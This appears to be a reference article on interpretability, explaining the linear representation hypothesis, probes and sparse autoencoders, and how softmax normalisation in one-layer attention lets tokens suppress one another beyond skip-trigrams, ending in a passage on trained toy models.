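# Non-linear feature representations in transformers and why linear methods can miss them

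## What it means for a transformer to represent a feature linearly

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It turns a text into vectors (long lists of numbers), transforms them layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the intermediate vectors represent and how the network computes with them. Most of their methods rely on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. This is roughly the idea that a network stores each feature it represents (for example, that the text is French or that the current sentence is a question) as a direction in the space of its internal vectors, and stores several features at once by adding their directions together.

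*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) introduced the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to machine learning, after a few earlier uses in psychology. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that the definitions behind it do not always agree. The disagreement matters in practice because, if the hypothesis fails for some feature, a tool that searches for directions will not find that feature, and the result will look the same as if the feature were absent.

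### From tokens to predictions

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix $W_E$ gives each token a starting vector, and every layer adds its output to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer reads from it with a linear map, computes on the result, and applies another linear map before adding its output back in.

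Layers come in two kinds. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. An attention layer moves information between positions. It runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs.

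Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. An attention head first computes a score for every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

(Implementations usually divide this by a constant as well, which one can fold into the matrices.) The softmax then turns the scores into shares that are positive and sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

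Finally the head computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ for each position, averages these vectors using the shares as weights, and maps the average back into the residual stream with an output matrix:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices fall into two groups. $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where the head attends and, together with the embedding, makes up the QK circuit. $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from there and makes up the OV circuit. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, one can multiply each group out into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry in the QK table measures how strongly one token attends to another, and each entry in the OV table measures how much attending to one token raises the prediction of another. Elhage and colleagues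 found patterns such as "keep … in mind" in these tables and called them skip-trigrams.

They also described a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all the shares $A_{ij}$, then run again with the shares frozen at those values. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens. Apart from layer normalisation, a rescaling step that they set aside, all the non-linearity in such a model therefore comes from computing the shares. They add in a footnote that the share one token receives strictly depends on every token in view, because every token's score enters the denominator.

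After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row $u_t$ for each token $t$. The dot product $u_t \cdot x$ is the token's logit, and one more softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For any two candidate tokens the normalising sum cancels out of the ratio:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = x \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

So at the end of the network, the feature "queen rather than king" has a direction by construction. Several of the best-known theoretical arguments for linearity start from this equation, but Lee and colleagues warn that such arguments apply only to the final vector. These arguments support no conclusions about the intermediate layers, where most interpretability research takes place.

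### What counts as a feature

A feature is a property of the input that a model's internal activity tracks, but a more precise definition is surprisingly hard to give. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", when it looks more like a mixture of two. The second counts any property that people can understand, but this excludes properties for which nobody yet has a concept, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might track. The third counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues preferred this definition, while admitting that it is slightly circular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026)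 uses the first and broadest definition, because its mathematics doesn't require a narrower one. There, a feature is a function from texts to numbers, whether or not any model computes it.

Whether a representation is linear can depend on the feature chosen. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. They used a linear classifier to predict the colour of the disc on each square from the model's activations, and it was right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they used the same method on the same network to predict whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-posed question until one specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

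### Three claims under one name

Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear in 2022 if the activation vector $x$ has the form

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + z_3 a_3 + \dots$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input and $a_i$ is a fixed vector that belongs to that feature. Two claims hide in this formula. One is that each feature is a single direction, so that one number gives its state. The other is that activations are sums, with each active feature contributing its own term regardless of what else is present. A third claim travels with them in much of the literature, namely that one can read a feature back out of the activations with a linear function.

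The sum claim is trivial if the list of vectors can grow without limit, because every input can then have its own vector and the "sum" has only one term. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and adds that the hypothesis becomes non-trivial only when the list is limited in size. In its examples, the list has 8 to 28 times as many vectors as there are dimensions. Researchers also expect the sum to be sparse, meaning that only a few of the listed features are active on a given text.

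A model can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature also looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. This interference occurs less often when features are rarer.

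Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis in the same way and dispute only the single-direction claim. They found features, such as the day of the week, that lie on a circle and so need two dimensions. In their revised hypothesis, each feature has its own low-dimensional subspace, and the activation is still a sparse sum of vectors from those subspaces. In their usage, these features are linear in that each occupies a flat subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

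Chris Olah, one of the authors of *Toy Models of Superposition*, responded in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the 2022 definition had run two ideas together, and he chose between them. On his revised account a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if a feature grows more intense by scaling up its vector. How many dimensions the feature occupies does not matter. His reason has to do with what is at stake for researchers: if some features turn out to be multidimensional, most existing work can adapt with little change, but if features do not add and scale, it is "back to the drawing board", starting with the question of how to interpret a network's weights at all. He also considered a third requirement, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, and left open whether it belongs in the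 definition. (The note is informal. Anthropic asks readers to take it as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.)

Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the 2022 wording could mean either that every feature a network uses is linear or that some are. Many researchers now think the circular features refute the "every" version. Most papers rely on the "some" version, but Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, since a defender can always reply that the claim doesn't cover a particular non-linear feature.

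### Linear storage and linear read-out

Researchers usually test the read-out claim with a linear probe. They collect activations from texts with and without the feature, fit a vector $b$ and a cut-off so that $b \cdot x$ separates the two groups as well as possible, and check the result on new texts. A probe can fail even when the feature is stored linearly. Garg and colleagues show why linear storage and linear read-out differ, and small examples are enough to see the difference.

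Suppose the features "cat" and "happy" have storage vectors $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (1, 1)$. These overlap, so the storage vector for "cat" is a bad probe because it also responds to "happy". But $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -1)$ gives 1 on the cat vector and 0 on the happy one, and $b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1)$ does the reverse. Both features can be read exactly, using different directions from the ones that store them. A probe needs to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' storage vectors.

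Suppose three features lie in the same plane, at $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 1)$ and $a_3 = (1, 1)$, and at most one is active at a time, always with strength 1. They are stored linearly, and anyone who knows the three vectors can tell which feature is active. But no purely linear function can recover all three values, because any vector $b$ that gives 0 for the first two features also gives $b \cdot a_3 = b \cdot a_1 + b \cdot a_2 = 0$ for the third, where it should give 1. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that linear read-out requires more dimensions than linear storage alone.

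A probe with a cut-off avoids the difficulty in this case. With $b = (1, 1)$, the third feature scores 2 and the others score 1, so a cut-off of 1.5 sorts them correctly. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls such a feature weakly linear, meaning that a flat boundary separates the cases that have it from those that lack it. A feature meets the stricter standard, ε-linear, if a linear function returns its value to within an error ε on every input. Only ε-linear features compose, meaning that later layers can safely build on them. A neuron in the next layer adds up weighted read-outs. Their sum is close to a count of the active features if each read-out is close to 0 or 1, but it could be almost anything if each is merely on the right side of its own cut-off. A high probe score therefore shows only that a feature is weakly linear.

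Being able to read out a feature linearly doesn't imply the sum claim either. Suppose two bits $p$ and $q$ produce the activation $(p, pq)$. The first coordinate equals $p$, so a linear readout recovers $p$ without error. But switching $p$ on moves the activation by $(1, 0)$ when $q$ is 0 and by $(1, 1)$ when $q$ is 1. Since $p$ has no fixed vector, the sum claim is false for these two features.

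### Computing a feature and storing it

The linear representation hypothesis concerns only how features map to activation vectors, not how the model computes those features from its input. Almost everything interesting that a language model computes is a non-linear function of its input, so this non-linearity is not evidence against the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues made the same distinction in 2022, writing that features are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input" and that only the map from features to activation vectors is linear.

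The standard illustration is XOR, the function of two bits that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Suppose the residual stream represents bits $p$ and $q$ along two orthogonal directions. The four possible inputs are then the corners of a square, and the two corners where XOR is 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. To see this algebraically, suppose a linear rule outputs 1 exactly when $w_1 p + w_2 q + c > 0$. To compute XOR, it would need $w_1 + c$ and $w_2 + c$ to be positive, and $c$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c$ to be zero or less. Adding the first pair gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, but adding the second gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$, which is a contradiction.

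An MLP layer has no trouble with it. Two ReLU neurons suffice:

$$\text{XOR}(p, q) = \text{ReLU}(p + q) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$$

The layer can add this number back into the residual stream along a third direction. Any later layer can then read it with a single dot product, so the representation is linear even though the computation that produced it was non-linear.

Before the MLP layer runs, the activations already determine the XOR because they contain both bits, but no single direction in activation space corresponds to it. A feature encoded this way is represented non-linearly, and a linear probe cannot recover it.

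Researchers often score probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (ties count half). A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. If the four corners are equally common, every direction scores exactly 0.5 on XOR. The positive corners get scores $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the negative ones get 0 and $w_1 + w_2$. $w_1$ is higher than 0 only when $w_1$ is positive, and $w_2$ is higher than $w_1 + w_2$ only when $w_1$ is negative, so those two comparisons together count as one win. The same reasoning about $w_2$ gives one win from the other two comparisons, for a total of two out of four. Accuracy can make the probe look better than this, because a linear rule that predicts positive whenever at least one bit is on classifies three of the four corners correctly.

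XOR at the corners of a square is a weak example of a non-linear representation, because a model that stores $p$ and $q$ thereby "contains" every function of $p$ and $q$, and few people would say that it represents them all. One can also describe the square as a perfectly linear representation of two features, $p$ and $q$. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that the non-linear encodings they could construct can be seen as linear ones "with more exotic features". A non-linear representation is interesting when the model goes on to use it. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A representation has formed when the feature can be decoded at some point in the network, which is all that a probe can give evidence for. The model uses the representation if altering it changes the output in the right way.

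A more powerful probe does not settle the matter either. A small neural network trained on the square would easily learn XOR, but it would compute XOR itself, as the MLP layer does, so its success would reveal little about the model. Concerns like this led researchers to use linear probes. But in 2021, Jennifer White and colleagues found that a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from language models more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

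### Why interpretability relies on linearity

Probes require somebody to name the feature beforehand. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to do without that. It is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

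$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a similar function, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the number or size of the active entries in $f$. After training, researchers try to identify what the texts that activate an entry have in common. As Garg and colleagues observe, both halves of the design rely on linearity. The decoder relies on features being stored linearly, and the encoder, a single linear map followed by a threshold, relies on being able to read them out in a nearly linear way.

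Steering uses the linear hypothesis to change a feature rather than read it. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's vector to the residual stream while the model runs, then observes the output. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this with an SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying it shifted the model's answers towards the bridge. Steering gives evidence about whether the model uses a feature, while a probe gives evidence about whether the model forms it. Steering also relies on the claim that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, because it assumes that a vector means the same thing whatever else the activation contains.

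All these tools rely on the fact that if an activation is a sum, a linear layer acts on each term separately: $W(z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2) = z_1 W a_1 + z_2 W a_2$. A researcher can therefore multiply one feature's vector by the weights of a later layer and see what that feature contributes there, without knowing about the thousands of others. If features don't combine by addition, the effect of each one depends on which other features are present, which is why Olah thought the meaning of the weights would be an open question again.

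Researchers have relied on the linear representation hypothesis far more often than they have tested it. Lee and colleagues sorted the literature by how each paper uses the hypothesis. Nearly forty papers used it to justify a linear method, six reported counterexamples, and one looked for the conditions under which it holds. Lee and colleagues consider the findings of the first group valid as observations about particular models. But where nobody tried a non-linear alternative, we cannot rule out that it would have found more.

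## How one token can suppress another in a single attention layer

The simplest transformer that can combine information from several tokens has one attention layer and no MLP. Elhage and colleagues claimed in 2021 that one can understand such a model as an ensemble of lookup tables. A bigram table predicts the next token from the current one alone. Each head then adds a table of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "earlier token A, current token B, so predict C". On this reading, each earlier token contributes separately to the logits, and the contributions add up. If that were exactly right, a one-layer model would satisfy the linear representation hypothesis almost trivially, because for a given current token, each earlier token would add a fixed vector to the residual stream, whatever else the text contained.

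Elhage and colleagues thought this amounted to a real understanding of the model. Once they had multiplied out the weights, they wrote, "all parameters are contextualized and understandable", and they compared the result to a giant linear regression, which is too big to hold in one's head but whose algorithm is fully understood. The tables also explained "bugs" that they often found in their models. A head stores its skip-trigrams as a product of two pairwise tables, so a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

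They hedged the claim in places, writing that a single attention layer is "mostly" a generalised linear model, but did not follow up on their footnote about the softmax denominator.

### A task that skip-trigrams cannot solve

In February 2023 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that the claim is false if one takes it as mathematics. When a head attends more to one token it must attend less to the others, so earlier tokens can interact, and a list of skip-trigrams leaves the interaction out. His example is a language with only four strings:

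ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

The model receives three characters and has to predict the fourth. T follows AC and BD, and F follows AD and BC, so the task is equivalent to XOR. Either of the first two characters alone leaves T and F equally likely.

Skip-trigrams can't solve this task because it requires computing XOR. The current token is always Q, so an ensemble of skip-trigrams adds one number for the first character and another for the second. This is a linear rule on two bits, which can't compute XOR.

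A single attention layer with two heads can do it. Shlegeris specified the heads by hand, giving each token a score (from the QK circuit, when attending from Q) and an effect (from the OV circuit):

| Token | Head 1: score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | none | 100,000 | none |
| B | 100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |
| C | 0 | predict T | 0 | predict F |
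| D | 0 | predict F | 0 | predict T |
| Q | −100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |

If the text starts with B, head 1 gives B nearly all its attention and writes nothing. If the text starts with A, head 1 attends to the second character and writes the correct answer for a text that starts with A. Head 2 does the reverse, so on any string only the head that writes the correct answer is active.

The scores are enormous only to keep the example simple. With scores of ±10, C would still receive 99.99 per cent of head 1's attention after A and about 0.005 per cent after B.

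Shlegeris thought that ordinary training would find a solution like this fairly easily. Adhikari (2025) later cited his argument in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, which reports that a one-layer model learned a name-matching task with two heads but not with one. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes another trained model whose heads use what they are *not* attending to.

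### Longer patterns do not close the gap

Longer patterns can solve this task. A skip-quadgram uses two earlier tokens, so it can express the rule "A and C, then Q, so predict T", and four such rules are enough. However, Shlegeris stated without proof that for any fixed length $n$, one-layer attention-only models can express functions that ensembles of skip-$n$-grams cannot, if the number of heads and the vocabulary size are unlimited. Later work makes this easy to prove.

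Start with a single head and a fixed current token. Let $r_j$ be the amount by which token $j$ would favour T over F if it had all the attention, and let $c$ be the contribution of the current token through the bigram table. The log-odds of T against F are then

$$\ell = c + \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} r_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it cannot change which answer wins. The sign of $\ell$ is the sign of $\sum_j e^{s_j}(r_j + c)$, which has one term per token and is therefore just a sum of skip-trigram contributions. So a one-head model always has the same top prediction as *some* ensemble of skip-trigrams, and it follows that one head cannot solve the XOR task. (The ensemble's entries generally differ from the ones in the head's own OV table, and its probabilities differ too.)

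With two heads, clearing both denominators produces terms that depend on pairs of tokens. With $k$ heads, the terms depend on up to $k$ tokens. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, use this to prove an exact limit on computing parity, the generalisation of XOR that is true when an odd number of bits are on. A layer with $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$, regardless of embedding dimension or arithmetic precision.

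The impossibility half generalises the first section's proof that no linear rule computes XOR. We add the log-odds of all the odd inputs and subtract the log-odds of all the even ones. A term that ignores at least one bit cancels out of this total, because flipping that bit switches the input between odd and even but leaves the term unchanged. If every term ignores some bit, the total is zero. But a correct rule has positive log-odds on every odd input and negative log-odds on every even one, so its total must be positive.

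The same argument applies to skip-$n$-grams. Each one depends on only $n-2$ earlier tokens, so Shlegeris claims that, at least for top predictions, an ensemble of them cannot compute the parity of $n-1$ bits but a layer with $n-1$ heads can. For probabilities, even a single head can do what no such ensemble can. Its output contains the factor $1/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. No sum of terms that each depend on a bounded number of tokens can equal this factor for contexts of every length.

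However, computing an arbitrary function can take many heads. Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^n$ heads suffice for every function of $n$ bits, and that almost all such functions need a number of heads that grows nearly as fast. Fewer heads can be enough if something non-linear reads their outputs. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) proves that if a polynomial of degree $D$ reads the outputs of $H$ heads, computing the parity of $n$ bits requires $D \times H \ge n$. One head with a quadratic read-out can therefore match two heads with a linear read-out. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses the same algebra to give a structural reason why parity was not linearly decodable from single heads in a model of modular addition.

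*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2024) gives a reason to think the gap matters beyond puzzles such as parity. It proves that a single attention layer with $H$ heads of dimension $d_h$ and a residual stream of dimension $d$ can memorise $Hd_h + d$ arbitrary pairings of a whole sequence with a next token, for sequences of any length. With the 12 heads of dimension 64 that Elhage and colleagues typically used, that makes 1,536 sequences, whereas skip-trigrams can fail on as few as four. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The paper's experiments don't show whether training finds the interactions, because they used contexts of two tokens, where skip-trigrams would have been enough.

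### Competition between skip-trigrams

Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, accepted the example but disputed what it showed. He described the behaviour as "competition between skip-trigrams". In his account, the QK table scores how strongly a head tends to attend to each token, and when several skip-trigrams could apply, those with higher scores take attention away from the others. He compared this to protein binding. A protein has a certain affinity for another, and a third protein with a higher affinity can block the two from binding. He argued that it is still correct to describe proteins by their affinities, as long as one remembers these second-order interactions.

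He admitted that although he knew skip-trigrams compete for attention, he "hadn't realized it could give rise to this behavior". He also thought Shlegeris had read a stronger claim into the paper than its authors intended. In the paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models", "independent" describes the heads, which do work independently of one another, and not the skip-trigrams within a head.

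The two agree about the mathematics but differ about whether one can still call the weights understood. Shlegeris's test is whether one can say what a parameter does without looking at the other parameters or at the data. The scores in his example fail this test because C's score of 0 in head 1 gives it full attention next to A and none next to B. No attention score means anything by itself, since adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged.

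He also sketched how this could matter in a real language model. Suppose a head suggests nouns related to the ones in a news article, and suppose its suggestions would be harmful in Python code. The head could attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing. A researcher who read its largest skip-trigrams would learn about the nouns and miss the fact that the head switches itself off in Python files. (He presented this as a possibility that nobody should assume away without evidence, and not as something he had found.)

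Olah replied that he cares most about how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, and that a table of affinities helps there because it covers combinations that never occurred in the data. Given the table and a list of which tokens can appear together, one can work out which tokens will block which others. This seems right to me, but he concedes that blocking depends on which tokens appear together, which is the point that matters for linearity.

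The contributions of different tokens no longer add, so one token's effect on the output depends on which others are present.

It is less clear how often this matters in trained language models. Shlegeris reported that participants in a research programme had looked into it, and his best summary was that skip-trigrams and bigrams describe a one-layer model "somewhat but not excellently". Olah's restatement of the framework in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2025 replaces tokens with features in both tables but doesn't address the normalisation.

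### Deriving softmax inhibition

Suppose a head attends over some set of tokens. Write $v_j = W_O W_V x_j$ for what it copies from token $j$ (its value, for short) and $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$ for the softmax denominator, so that the output is

$$h = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j.$$

Now put one more token, B, into the context, and ignore any effect of shifting the other tokens' positions. B adds a term to the numerator and a term to the denominator:

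$$h' = \frac{Z h + e^{s_B} v_B}{Z + e^{s_B}} = g\,h + (1-g)\,v_B, \qquad g = \frac{Z}{Z + e^{s_B}}.$$

B therefore adds its own value, weighted by its attention share $1-g$, and multiplies the attention output from the other tokens by $g$. The OV table shows only B's value. The multiplication is softmax inhibition, and it is B's only effect when $v_B$ is zero.

The factor $g$ is a smooth switch. It equals one half when $s_B = \ln Z$, and it is below 0.01 when $s_B$ exceeds $\ln Z$ by 5. Within one head, B reduces the shares of all other tokens by the same factor, because the ratio between any two of those shares is $e^{s_j - s_k}$ with or without B. Shlegeris's construction can suppress tokens selectively because it has a second head, which a different token switches off.

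When $v_B = 0$, B changes the head's output by $h' - h = -(1-g)h$, which points opposite to the output without B. If features combined by addition, B would contribute a fixed vector instead. The frozen-attention thought experiment from the first section hides this effect because B's term in the sum is exactly zero when the shares are frozen, and all of B's influence is in the shares that the first run recorded.

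Trained heads attend to some tokens from which they copy very little. Elhage and colleagues saw heads attend to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matched what the head responds to, and noted that the value vectors there are small. They therefore preferred diagrams that scale each attention share by the length of the value vector. These diagrams show more accurately what a head copies, but they hide tokens that only suppress others.

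### A worked example: carrier in the sign, suppressor in the size

The following example is original to this reference, and its numbers are chosen by hand. A head attends over a start token with score 0 and value 0. The context also contains exactly one of two carriers, which are tokens with nonzero values. Both carriers have score 2, and their values are $+v$ and $-v$. Token B, which may or may not be present, has score 5 and value 0. The current token is always the same, and its score is low enough to ignore.

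Exponentiating the scores gives 1 for the start token, 7.39 for the carrier and 148.41 for B. The carrier's share is $7.39/8.39 = 0.881$ without B and $7.39/156.80 = 0.047$ with B.

| Context | Output without B | Output with B |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier 1 | $+0.881v$ | $+0.047v$ |
| Carrier 2 | $-0.881v$ | $-0.047v$ |

All four outputs lie on one line. The sign shows which carrier is present and the size shows whether B is.

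If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe along $v$ detects B with an AUC of exactly 0.5. The two cases with B score $+0.047$ and $-0.047$, and the two without it score $+0.881$ and $-0.881$, so each case with B scores above one case without it and below the other. Reversing the probe doesn't change the AUC, and any other direction either rescales the four scores or makes them all equal. No linear probe on this output can therefore rank texts with B above texts without it better than guessing does. The absolute size of the output identifies B perfectly, since it falls below any cut-off between 0.047 and 0.881 only when B is present.

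B still controls what the model predicts. Let $v$ have length 1, and let the unembedding contain a token P with vector $10v$ and a token N with vector $-10v$. Suppose the current token gives a third token, O, a logit of 3 and adds nothing to the logits of P and N. With carrier 1 and no B in the context, the logits of P, N and O are 8.81, −8.81 and 3, and P gets a probability of 99.7 per cent. Adding B changes the logits to 0.47, −0.47 and 3, and O gets 90 per cent. The same happens for carrier 2 with N in place of P, so B suppresses both carriers' predictions. The linear unembedding can produce this effect without computing an absolute value, because B shrinks the logit of the token each carrier predicts and leaves O's logit unchanged.

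This also supports Shlegeris's remark that one head is enough to go beyond skip-trigrams. B lowers the log-odds of P against N by 16.7 with carrier 1 and raises them by the same amount with carrier 2. A skip-trigram entry for B has a single value, so it can't represent both effects. An ensemble of skip-trigrams could match the top predictions by having B promote O directly, but that would misdescribe the head, in which B promotes nothing.

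The example depends on several choices. If carrier 1 appeared in 90 per cent of texts, a probe along $-v$ would reach an AUC of 0.9, because low scores along $v$ would then usually occur with B. If both carriers were present, their values would cancel and the output would be zero with or without B. The claim also concerns only the position where the model makes its prediction, since at B's own position the residual stream contains B's embedding, which a linear probe would find. Layer normalisation rescales the whole vector, so it would erase the difference in size if the stream contained only the head's output. It would not if the stream also contained the current token's embedding, because the output's size relative to that embedding would be preserved.

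A linear probe misses B here mainly because the carriers' values are opposed. If the carriers had written perpendicular vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, a probe along $-(v_1+v_2)$ would score −0.881 without B and −0.047 with it, and would detect B perfectly. Such a probe exists whenever some direction has a positive dot product with every carrier's value, which is always true when the values are linearly independent. A head that writes in 64 dimensions can therefore have up to 64 carriers with independent values and leave B linearly readable. If there are more carriers and their values point in random directions, Wendel's theorem in geometry puts the chance of a perfect probe at one half for 128 carriers and at less than one in a million for 200. An imperfect probe could still do better than guessing, but no linear probe can beat 0.5 when the values balance, as $+v$ and $-v$ do.

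### Redescribing the example with linear features

A defender of linearity can reply that the example picks the wrong features, and that "B is present" should be replaced with "carrier 1 without B" and "carrier 2 without B". Each of these has a fixed vector, $+0.881v$ for the first and $-0.881v$ for the second, and the small outputs that remain when B is present count as noise. Cut-offs at $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ along $v$ detect the first and second features perfectly. On this description, the head stores two linear features in opposite directions, as the toy networks in the first section did with pairs of rare features.

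The redescription accounts for the activations to within 0.047. It also accounts for the predictions, since the first feature promotes P, the second promotes N, and the model predicts O when neither is active. It is enough for someone who only wants to know how the head's output affects the logits.

The list of features grows as the head does more. With $n$ carriers that never appear together and one strong suppressor, it needs $n$ features, one for each carrier in the absence of B. If there are instead $m$ suppressors of moderate and unequal strength, so that each combination shrinks the output by a different amount, the list needs a feature for every carrier with every combination, or $n \times 2^m$ in total. For 100 carriers and 10 suppressors, that is 102,400 features, while the head needs only 110 scores and 100 value vectors to produce them all. Lee, Davies and colleagues' warning from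 the first section applies here, because describing the output as a sum of features claims little if the list of features can grow without limit.

Carriers also suppress one another, which causes a different problem when they appear together. If a third carrier with score 2 joins carrier 1 and B is absent, each carrier gets a share of 0.468. The redescription predicts 0.881 for each, since both are present without B. Adding the two features' vectors therefore gives the wrong answer, and the features have to become "carrier 1 without B and without carrier 3", and so on.

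The defender can do better by letting features vary in strength. Under Olah's revised definition of linearity, scaling up a feature's vector makes the feature more intense. Each carrier then needs only one feature, and carrier 1 is present at strength 0.881, 0.468 or 0.047, depending on the context. This covers every case above without lengthening the list of features. The outputs are sums of carrier vectors, so the example does not contradict the linear representation hypothesis as a claim about carriers.

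B has no direction of its own in either version. In the first, B is present when none of the "without B" features is active, so recovering it requires checking that all of them are off. In the second, recovering B requires measuring the strength of whichever carrier is active. Both are non-linear operations on the activations. A later MLP layer could perform them with two neurons, since $\text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z) = |z|$, and could then write the result along a direction of its own. A one-layer model has no later MLP layer, but its predictions are still correct.

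Whether B is "represented" therefore depends on how one defines the word. The size of the head's output varies with B, so B is a non-linear feature in the sense used here. Treating it as one helps predict how the head will behave after further training, even if, as the defender may answer, the model acts only on the carriers and their strengths, and B is merely a cause of those strengths. Suppose training adds a new carrier with score 2 and a value of its own. B will immediately suppress it by the same factor as the others, although no weight was adjusted for that pair. One can predict this from B's single score in the QK table, but not from a list of "carrier without B" features, where the new combination would just be one more entry. Similarly, in Shlegeris's imagined news head, a researcher with a complete list of nouns and their strengths could describe every output correctly and still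 not notice that they all weaken in Python files.

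## Trained one-layer models in which unattended tokens matter

Shlegeris used hand-chosen weights to prove that one attention layer can let tokens interact, but gradient descent may find a simpler solution or none at all. Several researchers have since trained very small attention models and worked out what the models learned.

### Two heads with opposite preferences

Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe trained a one-layer attention-only model for *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*. Its inputs are sequences of integers from 0 to 11. Some sequences are pure noise. The others end in 0 and contain exactly two tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice. These two signal tokens determine the answer, whatever their order, so the model has to learn ten pairs. For example, the answer for 1 and 4 is 3.

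Because the current token in these sequences is always 0, a head that puts all its attention on a 3 copies the same vector every time. But the right answer also depends on the other signal token, which the head is not attending to.

The model had two heads of dimension 5, a residual stream of dimension 11 and no layer normalisation, and it solved the task perfectly. Each head learned to rank the signal tokens and gives nearly all its attention to the highest-ranked one in the context. Head 0 ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1 and head 1 ranks them in the reverse order, 1, 4, 3, 2, so when the context contains two different signal tokens, each head attends to a different one.

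The rankings also carry information about tokens that are absent. If head 0 attends to a 3, the context cannot contain a 2, because the 2 would have taken the attention. Promoting the pair 2+3 would then be pointless, and head 0 does not promote it. In idealised form (the trained weights are messier), the heads promote these pairs:

| Attended token | Head 0 promotes | Head 1 promotes |
|---|---|---|
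| 1 | 1+1 | 1+1, 1+2, 1+3, 1+4 |
| 2 | 1+2, 2+2, 2+3, 2+4 | 2+2 |
| 3 | 1+3, 3+3, 3+4 | 2+3, 3+3 |
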